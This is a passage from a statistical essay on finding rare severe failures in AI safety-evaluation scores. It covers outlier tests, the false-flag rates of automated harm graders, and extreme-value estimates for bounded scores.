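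Concentrating probability near the mean is a much better way to produce outliers. Klebanov, Antoch and colleagues (2017), in *Outliers and related problems*, describe a procedure called "put tail down". It moves a share p of a symmetric distribution's probability to the mean, taking the same proportion from every part of the distribution. The standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − p), so the unmoved values are now more standard deviations from the mean. If 90 per cent of a normal distribution moves to the mean, the share of outliers at κ = 5 rises from 6 in 10 million to 1.1 per cent, although no value has moved outwards.

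Refusals have a similar effect on test scores because they pile up at zero. Suppose a yes/no grader gives a share ε of answers a 1, for failure, and the rest a 0. The failures then lie √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 10 for a failure rate of 1 per cent but only 2 for 20 per cent. A developer could therefore turn the same bad answers from unremarkable values into extreme outliers by padding the test with harmless prompts.

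This also means that common failures cannot all be outliers. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/(1 + κ²) of cases can lie κ or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.8 per cent at κ = 5. If 10 per cent of answers are severe failures, most of them must lie less than 5 standard deviations above the mean. In the made-up system, the failures at 0.95 would no longer be outliers at κ = 5 if their share rose above about 3.5 per cent.

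### Distributions with a single peak

Klebanov and Volchenkova concede that three-point variables rarely occur in practice. Many real distributions have a single peak, with values becoming less common on either side. For these, Gauss's inequality lowers the maximum share of outliers to 4/(9κ²) if κ is above 2/√3 and the peak is at the mean.

The distribution that reaches this maximum equals 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is √(p/3), so the share of outliers is

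p(1 − κ√(p/3)).

Raising p moves more values away from zero, but it also increases the standard deviation, so a smaller share of those values count as outliers. The proportion of outliers is largest at p = 4/(3κ²), where it equals 4/(9κ²). At κ = 5, p is 4/75 and 1.8 per cent of values are outliers.

| Distribution | Bounded? | Share more than 5σ from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Yes | 0 |
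| Normal | No | 0.00006% |
| Made-up system | Yes | 0.01% |
| Exponential | No | 0.25% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | No | 0.5% |
| Single peak, maximum | Yes | 1.8% |
| Three-point, p just below 1/25 | Yes | Just below 4% |

Bounded distributions appear at both ends of the table, so we can infer little about the number of outliers from a bound alone. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has none because its most extreme values lie only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean.

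Klebanov and Volchenkova prove theorems showing that an analyst can't infer a heavy tail from a large number of outliers. They also suggest reversing the usual belief, so that heavier tails would go with fewer outliers. That is too strong as a general rule, because among the unbounded distributions in the table, the share of outliers rises with the heaviness of the tail.

### Ostensible heavy tails

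To get closer to real data, Klebanov and Volchenkova replaced the pile at zero with a narrow block. They drew 500 values from a mixture in which each value had a 71 in 75 chance of coming from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, and a 4 in 75 chance of coming from one between −1 and 1. At least six of the 500, or 1.2 per cent, lay more than five standard deviations from the mean. About 1.5 per cent of the mixture lies that far out, so the expected number in a sample of 500 is about seven, compared with 0.0003 for a normal distribution.

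In a second simulation, Klebanov and Volchenkova drew 5,000 values from a mixture of two normal distributions, with the same weights as in the first simulation. The common component had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rare one had a standard deviation of 1. This mixture is unbounded, but its tail is as thin as a normal tail. About 56 of the 5,000 values should lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. In a histogram of the values multiplied by 20, the tails looked heavy.

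They call this pattern "ostensible heavy tails". The distribution has a high peak near its mean. Outside the peak, the density stays nearly flat for some distance, then drops into a thin tail or ends. The peak contains most of the values and keeps the standard deviation small, so the flat region lies many standard deviations from the mean. An analyst sees many similar values and some scattered distant ones, as in a modest sample from a heavy-tailed distribution.

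Test scores can easily take this form on one side. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of prompts, scoring 0 on each, and its scores on the rest are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.127. Scores above 0.66, which make up 1.7 per cent of all cases, are then outliers at κ = 5. Yet above zero the survival function is S(x) = 0.05(1 − x), a straight line that reaches 0 at x = 1.

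The made-up system doesn't fit the pattern, because it has no level stretch between its ordinary scores and its failures. A count of outliers cannot distinguish a system whose scores thin out gradually from one with an isolated group of failures, because both can have the same share of cases beyond five standard deviations.

Klebanov and Volchenkova also question the standard advice to protect averages against outliers with robust estimators, which are less sensitive to extreme values. They argue that if outliers keep making up a positive share of a growing sample, Theorem 2.1 implies that the variance is finite, so the ordinary average will converge anyway. They accept that outliers can still distort the average of a small sample. Another reason to be wary of robust methods for safety scores is that a median or trimmed average of the made-up system's scores would be almost the same with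 or without its severe failures, which are the cases the evaluator is trying to find.

### Outlier-prone and outlier-resistant distributions

An older line of work reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bounded distributions because it relies on gaps. Neyman and Scott (1971), in *Outlier Proneness of Phenomena and of Related Distributions*, count the largest of n values as an outlier if its distance from the second largest is more than k times the range of all the others:

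X₍ₙ₎ − X₍ₙ₋₁₎ > k(X₍ₙ₋₁₎ − X₍₁₎).

They apply this to families of distributions. A family is completely outlier-prone if, for any k and n, it has members for which the probability of an outlier is as close to 1 as we like. The gamma and lognormal families meet this condition, but the normal family does not, because the probability is the same for every mean and standard deviation.

Green (1976), in *Outlier-prone and outlier-resistant distributions*, classifies individual distributions by how far apart the two largest values are as the sample grows. A distribution is absolutely outlier-resistant if, for every positive d, the probability that the gap between them exceeds d tends to zero. It is absolutely outlier-prone if, for some positive d, this probability stays above a fixed positive number in all large samples. Green defines relative versions in the same way, using the ratio of the two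 values instead of the gap.

A normal distribution is resistant in both senses. As Dudley explains, the largest of n normal values grows only about as fast as √(log n), so it stays close to the second largest. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the two largest values averages 1 at every sample size, which makes the distribution absolutely prone. But those values keep growing with sample size, so their ratio approaches 1 and the distribution is relatively resistant. A Pareto distribution is prone in both senses.

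Every bounded score is resistant in both senses, as long as it can exceed 0. Let b be its right endpoint, the highest value it can take, and let d be any small distance. Each score has a positive probability of falling within d of b. A large enough sample will therefore almost certainly contain at least two such scores, so the top two will differ by at most d. Since d can be as small as we like, the gap between the top two tends to 0 and their ratio tends to 1.

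This does not contradict Klebanov and Volchenkova, who count how many values lie far from the mean. Green's criterion concerns only whether the highest value stands alone. A variable that Klebanov, Antoch and colleagues construct shows how the two can come apart. It is symmetric, lies between −1 and 1, and satisfies

P(|Y| ≤ x) = x^α, with α ≈ 0.089.

About 4.2 per cent of the distribution's values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27 per cent for a normal distribution, and this share does not depend on the sample size. None lie more than five standard deviations away, because that distance is 1.03, which is outside the distribution's bounds. In a sample of size n, the probability that the largest absolute value is at least double the second largest is 2^(−α(n − 1)), which is 57 per cent for n = 10 and 0.2 per cent for n = 100.

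The same formula shows why resistance in large samples is of little use to an evaluator with a fixed number of prompts. For any fixed n, the probability approaches 1 as α goes to 0, whether the ratio is 2 or any other value. The family of all bounded distributions is therefore completely outlier-prone in Neyman and Scott's sense, even though every score distribution in it that can exceed 0 is resistant in Green's sense. The sample size needed for resistance to appear depends on the distribution.

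### When a failure stands alone

For a rare kind, a small group of cases whose scores follow a different distribution from the rest, the sample size at which this happens depends mainly on how rare it is. Suppose that a rare kind accounts for all the severe failures, so that it makes up a share ε of cases. The probability that an evaluation of m independent cases contains exactly one is

mε(1 − ε)^(m − 1).

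For small ε, this probability is greatest when m is about 1/ε, where it is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. A lone failure is therefore less likely than not at any sample size. In the made-up system, where ε is one in 10,000, the probabilities are as follows.

| Cases (m) | Expected failures | No failure | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
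| 30,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Above 99.9% |

If the sample contains exactly one failure, its score of 0.95 is more than three times the next highest score, which cannot exceed 0.3. That score is an outlier under both the distance rule and the ratio rule with r = 3. If the sample contains two failures, both score 0.95, so there is no gap between the top two scores and neither is an outlier under the ratio rule, even though the evidence of a problem is stronger. Both are still outliers under the distance rule, since in a sample of 10,000 or more they would typically lie about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

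This can happen even when the failures have different scores. A test of a million cases would contain about 100 failures. If their scores were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the top two would differ by about 0.001 on average, but the lowest would still be at least 0.6 above the highest ordinary score. An evaluator who relies on gaps should therefore look for a wide gap anywhere among the high scores, because the gap between the top two shrinks toward zero as failures accumulate.

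## Recognising a rare failure among scores already collected

Suppose the developer's 1,000 test prompts in the made-up example happen to produce one severe failure. The sample then has 999 scores below 0.3 and one of 0.95, which anyone who sorts the scores will see. Evaluators with hundreds of topics and models to check often use an outlier rule instead, but the usual rules make assumptions that bounded scores can break. Even when a rule flags the high score, the evaluator has to find out whether the answer was harmful or the grader made a mistake.

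### Rules based on the mean and standard deviation

The standard-deviation rule flags a score x if

(x − x̄)/s > k,

where x̄ and s are the sample's mean and standard deviation and k is usually 3 or 5. Here x̄ is about 0.101 and s about 0.060, so the score of 0.95 is 14.2 standard deviations above the mean. The cut-off is a score of 0.28 for k = 3 and 0.40 for k = 5, and either separates the failure from the rest.

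A fixed k ignores the size of the sample, although the highest of a million scores will usually be further out than the highest of 20. Grubbs' test allows for this. Its one-sided version computes the same distance for the highest score, G = (X₍ₘ₎ − x̄)/s, and declares an outlier if

G > ((m − 1)/√m) × √(t²/(m − 2 + t²)).

Here t is the value that a Student's t variable with m − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/m, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With α = 5 per cent and m = 1,000, the cut-off is about 3.88, far below 14.2.

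NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, applies the test to eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. G is 2.47, above the cut-off of 2.03, so the test identifies 245.57 as an outlier. The standard-deviation rule with k = 3 would not have flagged it, because G cannot exceed (m − 1)/√m, which is 2.47 for eight values.

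Grubbs' test assumes that the data, apart from the suspected outlier, roughly follow a normal distribution, but evaluation scores often don't. The earlier model refuses 95 per cent of prompts, and its scores on the rest are evenly spread. In a sample of 1,000 of its scores, about 24 will exceed the Grubbs cut-off. The test will therefore almost always label the highest score an outlier, even though it comes from the same even spread as the other non-refusal scores.

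Yes/no grades cause the opposite problem, because common failures cannot be outliers. A failure lies more than k standard deviations above the mean only if the failure rate ε is below 1/(1 + k²), which is 10 per cent for k = 3 and 3.8 per cent for k = 5. With k = 3, a model that fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts has 20 outliers, while one that fails on 120 has none.

### Failures that hide one another

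Failures can mask one another even when they make up far less than 10 per cent of a large test, if the evaluator examines small groups. Suppose that one topic has 20 prompts and that its failures all score 0.95. The Grubbs statistic G is typically about 4.1 with one failure and 2.9 with two. Three failures raise the mean and standard deviation so much that G falls to 2.3, below the cut-off of 2.56 for 20 values, and the Grubbs test flags none of them.

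Statisticians call this masking. NIST explains that it can occur when a test allows for fewer outliers than the data contain. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes the generalized extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test, which needs only an upper limit on the number of outliers. The test finds the score furthest from the mean, measures that distance in standard deviations and removes the score. It then recalculates the mean and standard deviation and repeats these steps up to the limit. The number of the last step at which the distance exceeds its cut-off is the number of outliers. In the topic with three failures, the first distance is below its cut-off, but the third is about 3.9, above its cut-off of 2.65, so the test finds all three.

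Another remedy is to measure distance in a way that outliers barely affect. In *The identification of multiple outliers*, Davies and Gather (1993) define outliers by their position relative to a model of the good observations. They compare methods by their breakdown point, roughly the share of bad values a method can tolerate before it fails completely. Robust methods and outward testing, which starts with the least extreme suspects, both reach the highest possible breakdown point, but robust methods perform better in the worst case. Davies and Gather base a concrete rule on a suggestion by Frank Hampel.

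The usual rule of this type replaces the mean with the median M and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances |xᵢ − M|. It flags a score if

(x − M)/(1.4826 × MAD) > k,

often with k = 3 or 3.5. The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normal data. In the made-up example, M is about 0.094 and the MAD about 0.039, so the failure lies 15 units above the median. The table shows what happens to both distances as the number of failures rises.

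| Failures at 0.95 among 1,000 scores | Standard deviations above the mean | Scaled MADs above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 12.7 |

With 100 failures, the standard-deviation rule at k = 3 flags none of them and the MAD rule flags them all. But the MAD is zero when more than half the scores are equal, which happens if the model refuses most prompts. The formula then divides by zero. If we treat the result as an infinite distance, the rule flags every answer that isn't a refusal as an outlier, as the quartile rule also can.

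### Gap tests

Gap tests compare the highest score with its neighbours. Dixon's Q divides the gap between the top two scores by the range of the whole sample:

Q = (X₍ₘ₎ − X₍ₘ₋₁₎)/(X₍ₘ₎ − X₍₁₎).

The ratio rule of Klebanov and colleagues divides the highest score by the second highest, X₍ₘ₎/X₍ₘ₋₁₎. In a sample of 1,000, the highest ordinary score is typically about 0.26, so a single failure at 0.95 gives a Q of about 0.72 and a ratio of about 3.6. Both are large, but a second failure at 0.95 would reduce Q to 0 and the ratio to 1.

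A ceiling of 1 can also make the ratio rule impossible to satisfy. If the top score must be three times the next, no score can qualify once any other score exceeds one third. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Marks of 10 and 3 on Bloom's scale from 1 to 10 have a ratio of 3.3, but converting them to a scale from 0 to 1 raises it to 4.5. Dixon's Q is the same on both scales, but on coarse rubrics two bad answers will often get the same mark, which makes Q 0.

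### When a threshold is enough

An evaluator who has already set a threshold for severe failures needs none of these tests. If the threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.95 is a severe failure whatever the other 999 scores are, even if 99 of them are also 0.95.

The threshold has to suit the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold for two automated graders on the same answers. With a grader that marks from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6 per cent when marks of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did. With a grader that marks from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent because most marks were close to 0 or 10.

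An outlier rule is still useful for choosing which answers below the threshold to read. In the made-up system, a lone score of 0.6 would not count as a severe failure, but it would lie about nine standard deviations above the mean and might come from a rare kind of prompt that sometimes produces worse answers. Outlier rules also help with a new grader when people haven't yet agreed what its scores mean.

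### Failure or grading error?

A score of 0.95 may be wrong. Let c be the share of severe failures that the grader catches, and w the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = εc/(εc + (1 − ε)w).

Suppose that the failure rate ε is 1 in 10,000, and that the grader catches a share c of 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags a share w of 1 in 1,000 of the other answers. Among a million answers, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags about 1,000 other answers, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false flag, but under a 9 per cent chance of producing a correct one.

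For half the flags to be correct, w would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 33,000 harmless answers without a false flag to be 95 per cent confident that a grader's w is that low.

### Measured error rates

Published checks of graders are much smaller than that, and most find far higher error rates. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave to AdvBench requests. The prompts used GCG, an attack that appends optimised text to a request. One annotator judged 48 of the answers harmful. The graders included three safety classifiers and a search for refusal phrases, which counts any answer without such a phrase as harmful.

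In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label each of 1,250 answers in four harm categories. Of the resulting 5,000 decisions, 146 were "harmful". They then graded the same answers with GPT-5. *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input, checked its own grader against people on 500 answers, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) did the same on 270. The last column of the table applies each grader's measured error rates to a system in which 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful.

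| Grader | Harmful / all | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags correct | Flags correct at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases (Wan and colleagues) | 48 / 1,040 | 7 | 27 | 60% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 48 / 1,040 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 48 / 1,040 | 21 | 6 | 82% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation (Wan and colleagues) | 48 / 1,040 | 35 | 45 | 22% | 0.06% |
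| GPT-5 (Hu and colleagues) | 146 / 5,000 | 76 | 233 | 23% | 0.1% |
| Language model (*SARSteer*) | 186 / 500 | 3 | 43 | 81% | 0.07% |
| Language model (*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*) | about 195 / 270 | 26 | 10 | 94% | 0.07% |

The last column probably makes the results look worse than they would be in ordinary use. Most of the harmless answers in these checks were replies to harmful requests, and such replies are easier to mistake for failures than a recipe or a poem. Still, w would have to be hundreds of times lower on ordinary answers than in most of these checks for half the flags to be correct.

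The table also shows that a high share of correct flags can be uninformative. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, 94 per cent of flags were correct mainly because about 72 per cent of the sample was harmful. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent by dividing the 10 false flags by all 270 answers. Dividing by the roughly 75 harmless answers instead gives a rate of about 13 per cent.

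Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when failures are rare. Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 grader agreed with the human severity label in 93.4 per cent of decisions, but a grader that called every answer safe would have agreed in 97.1 per cent. When the GPT-5 grader flagged an answer as harmful, it was correct 23 per cent of the time, and adding a few labelled examples to its instructions raised this to 26 per cent at best. On the prompts, where harm was much more common, 82 per cent of its flags were correct.

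Graders also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that three of four language-model graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a grader disagreed with human labels on 13.6 per cent of texts, most often by calling harmless text hateful. An evaluator therefore can't take a correction made for one grader and apply it to another.

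These errors can change a comparison between models. In Wan and colleagues' human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corresponding rates were 4.4 and 1.9 per cent with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5 and 7.7 per cent with OpenAI Moderation.

### Regrading and human review

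A second automated grader would help much more if its errors were independent of the first grader's. In the example with 1,090 flags, an independent second grader with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and only 1 of the 1,000 false ones, so nearly 99 per cent of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it also confirmed half of the false flags, only 14 per cent of the confirmed flags would be correct.

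There is good evidence that graders share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had scored above 0.5, from four models under five types of attack, and had people relabel them. They judged 1,437, or 22 per cent, harmful. (The paper prints 78 per cent next to this count and 22 per cent next to the 5,205 harmless answers, apparently by mistake.)

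The researchers then tried four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found accuracy close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Every answer in the set had already convinced one grader, so the result is weaker evidence about graders in general than the paper's title implies, but it is the right test of a second opinion. On some types of request, the graders were almost unanimous but wrong.

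False flags also accumulate when evaluators make many attempts to find a failure. One attack in the paper, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeds if the grader flags any of them. With a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000, it would almost certainly be scored as a success against a model that never produced a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 8 per cent of flags are correct and errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one real failure.

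Human review is slower but feasible for rare failures, because only the flagged answers need reading, about 1,090 out of a million in the example. Reading them can also reveal why a grader errs. All 43 false flags in *SARSteer* were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest something harmless. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 answers, and the phrase search classified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer who finds such a pattern can fix the grader and run it again.

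Reviewing flagged answers doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. The ten missed failures in the example are among almost 999,000 unflagged answers, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of those at random to find one. Disagreement between graders can narrow the search. Wan and colleagues' eight graders disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

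Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wan and colleagues' annotator could judge whether code would work but sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Reviewers also need to agree on what they are judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice, but a reviewer with a stricter definition of harm might not.

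### Why outliers should stay in the data

Analysts often delete outliers so that extreme values do not distort an average or a fitted curve. NIST advises correcting a value that is in error, or deleting it if it cannot be corrected, but warns against deleting a value without a reason to think it is wrong. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system fails has no reason to think a score is wrong just because it is high.

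Suppose a system fails severely on 1 prompt in 200, so a test of 1,000 prompts contains about five failures. Deleting the top 1 per cent of scores will almost always remove them all. The rule of three, applied to the remaining 990 scores, then gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, below the true rate of 0.5 per cent. Deleting every score more than three standard deviations above the mean would have the same effect.

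An evaluator should change a high score only after a reviewer has read the answer and found the grade wrong, and should keep the original grade on record. Reviewers should also check a random sample of low scores in the same way. If high scores indicate failure and reviewers check only those, their corrections can only lower the reported failure rate, even if the grader misses more failures than it wrongly reports.

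## Extreme-value theory when scores have a ceiling

Outlier rules and human review apply to scores an evaluator already has. Extrapolating beyond those scores requires extreme-value theory, which rests on two theorems that cover most smooth distributions, with or without a ceiling. The theorems usually don't cover scores that can take only a few values, such as rubric marks.

### The highest of many scores

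Let Mₘ be the highest of m independent scores. It is at most x only if all m scores are, so

P(Mₘ ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))^m ≈ e^(−mS(x)).

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) proves that the error in this approximation never exceeds S(x), whatever the distribution.

As m grows, the highest score from a bounded distribution closes in on the distribution's right endpoint. To see how it gets there, we have to magnify the shrinking gap. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the rescaled maximum (Mₘ − bₘ)/aₘ, where the constants aₘ > 0 and bₘ may depend on m. If its distribution approaches a limit that is not a single point, then apart from location and scale the limit must be

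G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx > 0.

In the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the limiting distribution of the rescaled maximum is Fréchet if the shape parameter ξ is positive, Gumbel if it is zero and Weibull if it is negative. In the Gumbel case, its distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)). The central limit theorem gives a similar result for averages whenever the variance is finite, as it is for any bounded score. For some bounded scores, however, the rescaled maximum has no such limit.

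The ordinary prompts in the made-up system do have one. Their scores never exceed 0.3, and if v = 1 − x/0.3 is the fraction of the range still above x, then

S(x) = v⁴(5 − 4v).

Close to 0.3, the tail probability is about 5v⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts, m, by 16 therefore halves the typical gap between the highest score and 0.3. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is typically about 0.033. As m grows, the distribution of the highest score, suitably rescaled, approaches a Weibull distribution with ξ = −1/4.

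### Scores above a high threshold

A sample has only one maximum, which is little to base an estimate on. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem allows an evaluator to use every score above a high threshold u. If the maxima have a limit with shape ξ, then as u approaches the right endpoint, the amounts by which scores exceed u approach a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

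The scale σ depends on u, and for ξ = 0 the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). If a share ζ of all cases exceeds u, we can solve for the one-in-n score:

Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/ξ)((nζ)^ξ − 1).

This formula extrapolates. An evaluator estimates ζ, σ and ξ from a sample of m cases and then sets n far above m.

How Q(n) changes as n grows depends on the sign of ξ. If ξ is positive, Q(n) increases without limit, and the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, Q(n) increases by the same amount each time n is multiplied by ten. If ξ is negative, (nζ)^ξ shrinks to zero and Q(n) levels off at u − σ/ξ, which is the model's estimate of the right endpoint.

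### Which values of ξ a bounded score can have

Suppose that scores follow a Beta(a,b) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a − 1)(1 − x)^(b − 1). Near 1 the first factor is almost constant, so integrating the second from x to 1 gives

S(x) ≈ C(1 − x)^b

for some constant C. If the threshold is at a distance δ = 1 − u from the ceiling, the probability that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is then about

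S(u + y)/S(u) ≈ (1 − y/δ)^b.

This is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = −1/b and σ = δ/b. The other parameter, a, affects only the low end of the scale, so it doesn't appear in the formula. Multiplying every score by 0.3 doesn't change ξ either, so the ordinary prompts, with b = 4, again have ξ = −1/4.

The same calculation applies when a harm H has a Pareto distribution and is scored as X = 1 − 1/H. A share δ^α of cases scores within δ of the ceiling, so the scores have ξ = −1/α. The harm itself has ξ = +1/α, so converting it to a bounded score reverses the sign of ξ.

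A bounded score can also have ξ = 0. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, give a family of examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest is

S(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)).

Set the threshold at a distance δ below 1 and measure exceedances in units of δ². Then

S(1 − δ + δ²z)/S(1 − δ) = exp(1/δ − 1/(δ − δ²z)) → e^(−z) as δ → 0.

The limit is exponential, so ξ is 0. Scores like these would arise from the rule 1 − 1/H if H − 1 had an exponential distribution. The probability of a score above x falls faster than any power of 1 − x as x approaches 1. The one-in-n score rises slowly, from 0.87 at n = 1,000 to 0.93 at a million and 0.95 at a billion.

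No bounded score can have a positive ξ, because that would require a power-law tail, which a score with a maximum cannot have.

The table shows how ξ relates to the density just below a ceiling of 1. The last column gives the factor by which the typical gap between the highest score and the ceiling shrinks when the number of cases rises tenfold.

| ξ | S(x) near the ceiling | Density near the ceiling | Example | Gap shrinks by |
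|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1 − x)^0.5 | Rises without limit | Beta(1, 0.5) | 100 |
| −1 | 1 − x | Level | Even spread | 10 |
| −0.5 | (1 − x)² | Falls in a straight line to zero | Beta(2,2) | 3.2 |
| −0.25 | (1 − x)⁴ | Flattens out at zero | Beta(2,4) | 1.8 |
| 0 | exp(−1/(1 − x)) | Falls faster than any power | exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)) | 1.3 (from 1,000 to 10,000) |

A method that assumes ξ = 0 will therefore be inaccurate on most bounded scores unless it first transforms them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse forecasts that treat the upper tail as exponential. For a Beta(2,2) distribution, the error from assuming the wrong shape stays comparable to the error from chance, however large the evaluation set. The Gumbel-tail method also assumes an exponential tail, but it first stretches the scores over the entire number line.

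### Fitting the model

The simplest way to fit a generalized Pareto distribution is to match its mean and variance. They are

mean = σ/(1 − ξ) and variance = σ²/((1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)),

so mean²/variance is 1 − 2ξ. Solving for the two parameters gives

ξ = ½(1 − mean²/variance) and σ = mean × (1 − ξ).

As a check, suppose the scores above u are uniformly distributed over a range of length δ. Their exceedances have mean δ/2 and variance δ²/12, so the ratio mean²/variance is 3. This gives ξ = −1, the correct value for a uniform distribution.

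For the ordinary prompts we can use the exact mean and variance, which removes sampling error and leaves only the error of the approximation. The highest 5 per cent of scores lie above 0.197. They exceed it by 0.0218 on average, with a variance of 0.000303, so mean²/variance is about 1.577. The fitted parameters are ξ = −0.288 and σ = 0.0281, and the estimated endpoint is

0.197 + 0.0281/0.288 ≈ 0.295.

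The true values are −0.25 and 0.3. The fitted model puts the one-in-a-million score at 0.291, and the exact figure for ordinary prompts is 0.294. Only about one ordinary prompt in 2.4 million scores above the estimated endpoint. These estimates are good for the prompts that produced the data, but the model assigns zero probability to a score of 0.95, which one prompt in 10,000 gets.

The theorem describes a limit, so the fit improves as the threshold rises. But in a real sample, a higher threshold leaves fewer scores to fit.

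| Scores used | Threshold | Fitted ξ | Estimated endpoint | Scores available if m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 0.175 | −0.302 | 0.292 | 100 |
| Highest 5% | 0.197 | −0.288 | 0.295 | 50 |
| Highest 1% | 0.233 | −0.271 | 0.298 | 10 |
| Highest 0.1% | 0.263 | −0.260 | 0.2995 | 1 |
| True values | | −0.25 | 0.3 | |

With 50 exceedances, sampling error is a much bigger problem than the choice between these thresholds. The standard error of ξ is about 0.15. If the average exceedance stays the same, moving ξ by one standard error changes the estimated endpoint from 0.295 to about 0.27 or 0.38. A sample that gives a ξ of zero or more gives no finite estimate of the endpoint.

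Analysts often choose a threshold u by plotting the average exceedance over u against u. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so when ξ is negative it falls to zero at the endpoint. Analysts look for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight, then check that the fitted ξ changes little when they raise the threshold further. The choice is partly subjective because each point at the right-hand end of the plot averages only a handful of scores.

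A fixed rule avoids the judgement. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) use the √N highest values from a sample of N, or about 32 scores out of 1,000. They want a classifier, for uses such as cancer screening, that misses fewer than one in N positive cases after training on only N positive cases. The cut-off must therefore lie beyond every positive case in the data, so they also have to extrapolate. Their guarantee requires the tail to approach the generalized Pareto form quickly, and they describe the analysis as an optimistic scenario.

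The distribution of the maximum approaches its limiting form at very different speeds, depending on how the scores are distributed. For a sample of m evenly spread scores, *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* bounds the error from using the limiting distribution by (1 + log m)/m, or 0.8 percentage points at m = 1,000. For normally distributed values, the error shrinks no faster than 1/log m, so even a million-fold increase in sample size reduces it only a little.

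Convergence is also slow in the bounded example with ξ = 0. Its highest 5 per cent of scores lie above 0.75, and matching their exact mean and variance gives ξ = −0.39 and an endpoint of 0.907. The true endpoint is 1, and about one case in 17,000 scores above 0.907. An evaluator would conclude that scores above 0.91 were impossible, even though the theorem applies and there is no sampling error.

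### Estimates below the highest observed score

An estimated endpoint can fall below a score the evaluator has already seen. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts, the highest score is typically about 0.267. If a sample had the usual average exceedance above 0.197 but a fitted ξ of −0.6, the estimated endpoint would be 0.255. Fraga Alves and Neves point out that the usual estimators for negative ξ can all produce this result.

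They propose an estimator that never falls below the sample maximum. In a sample of m scores, it adds to the maximum a weighted average of the gaps between the score ranked k + 1 from the top and the k scores from that rank down:

endpoint ≈ X₍ₘ₎ + Σ aᵢ(X₍ₘ₋ₖ₎ − X₍ₘ₋ₖ₋ᵢ₎), with aᵢ = log((k + i + 1)/(k + i))/log 2,

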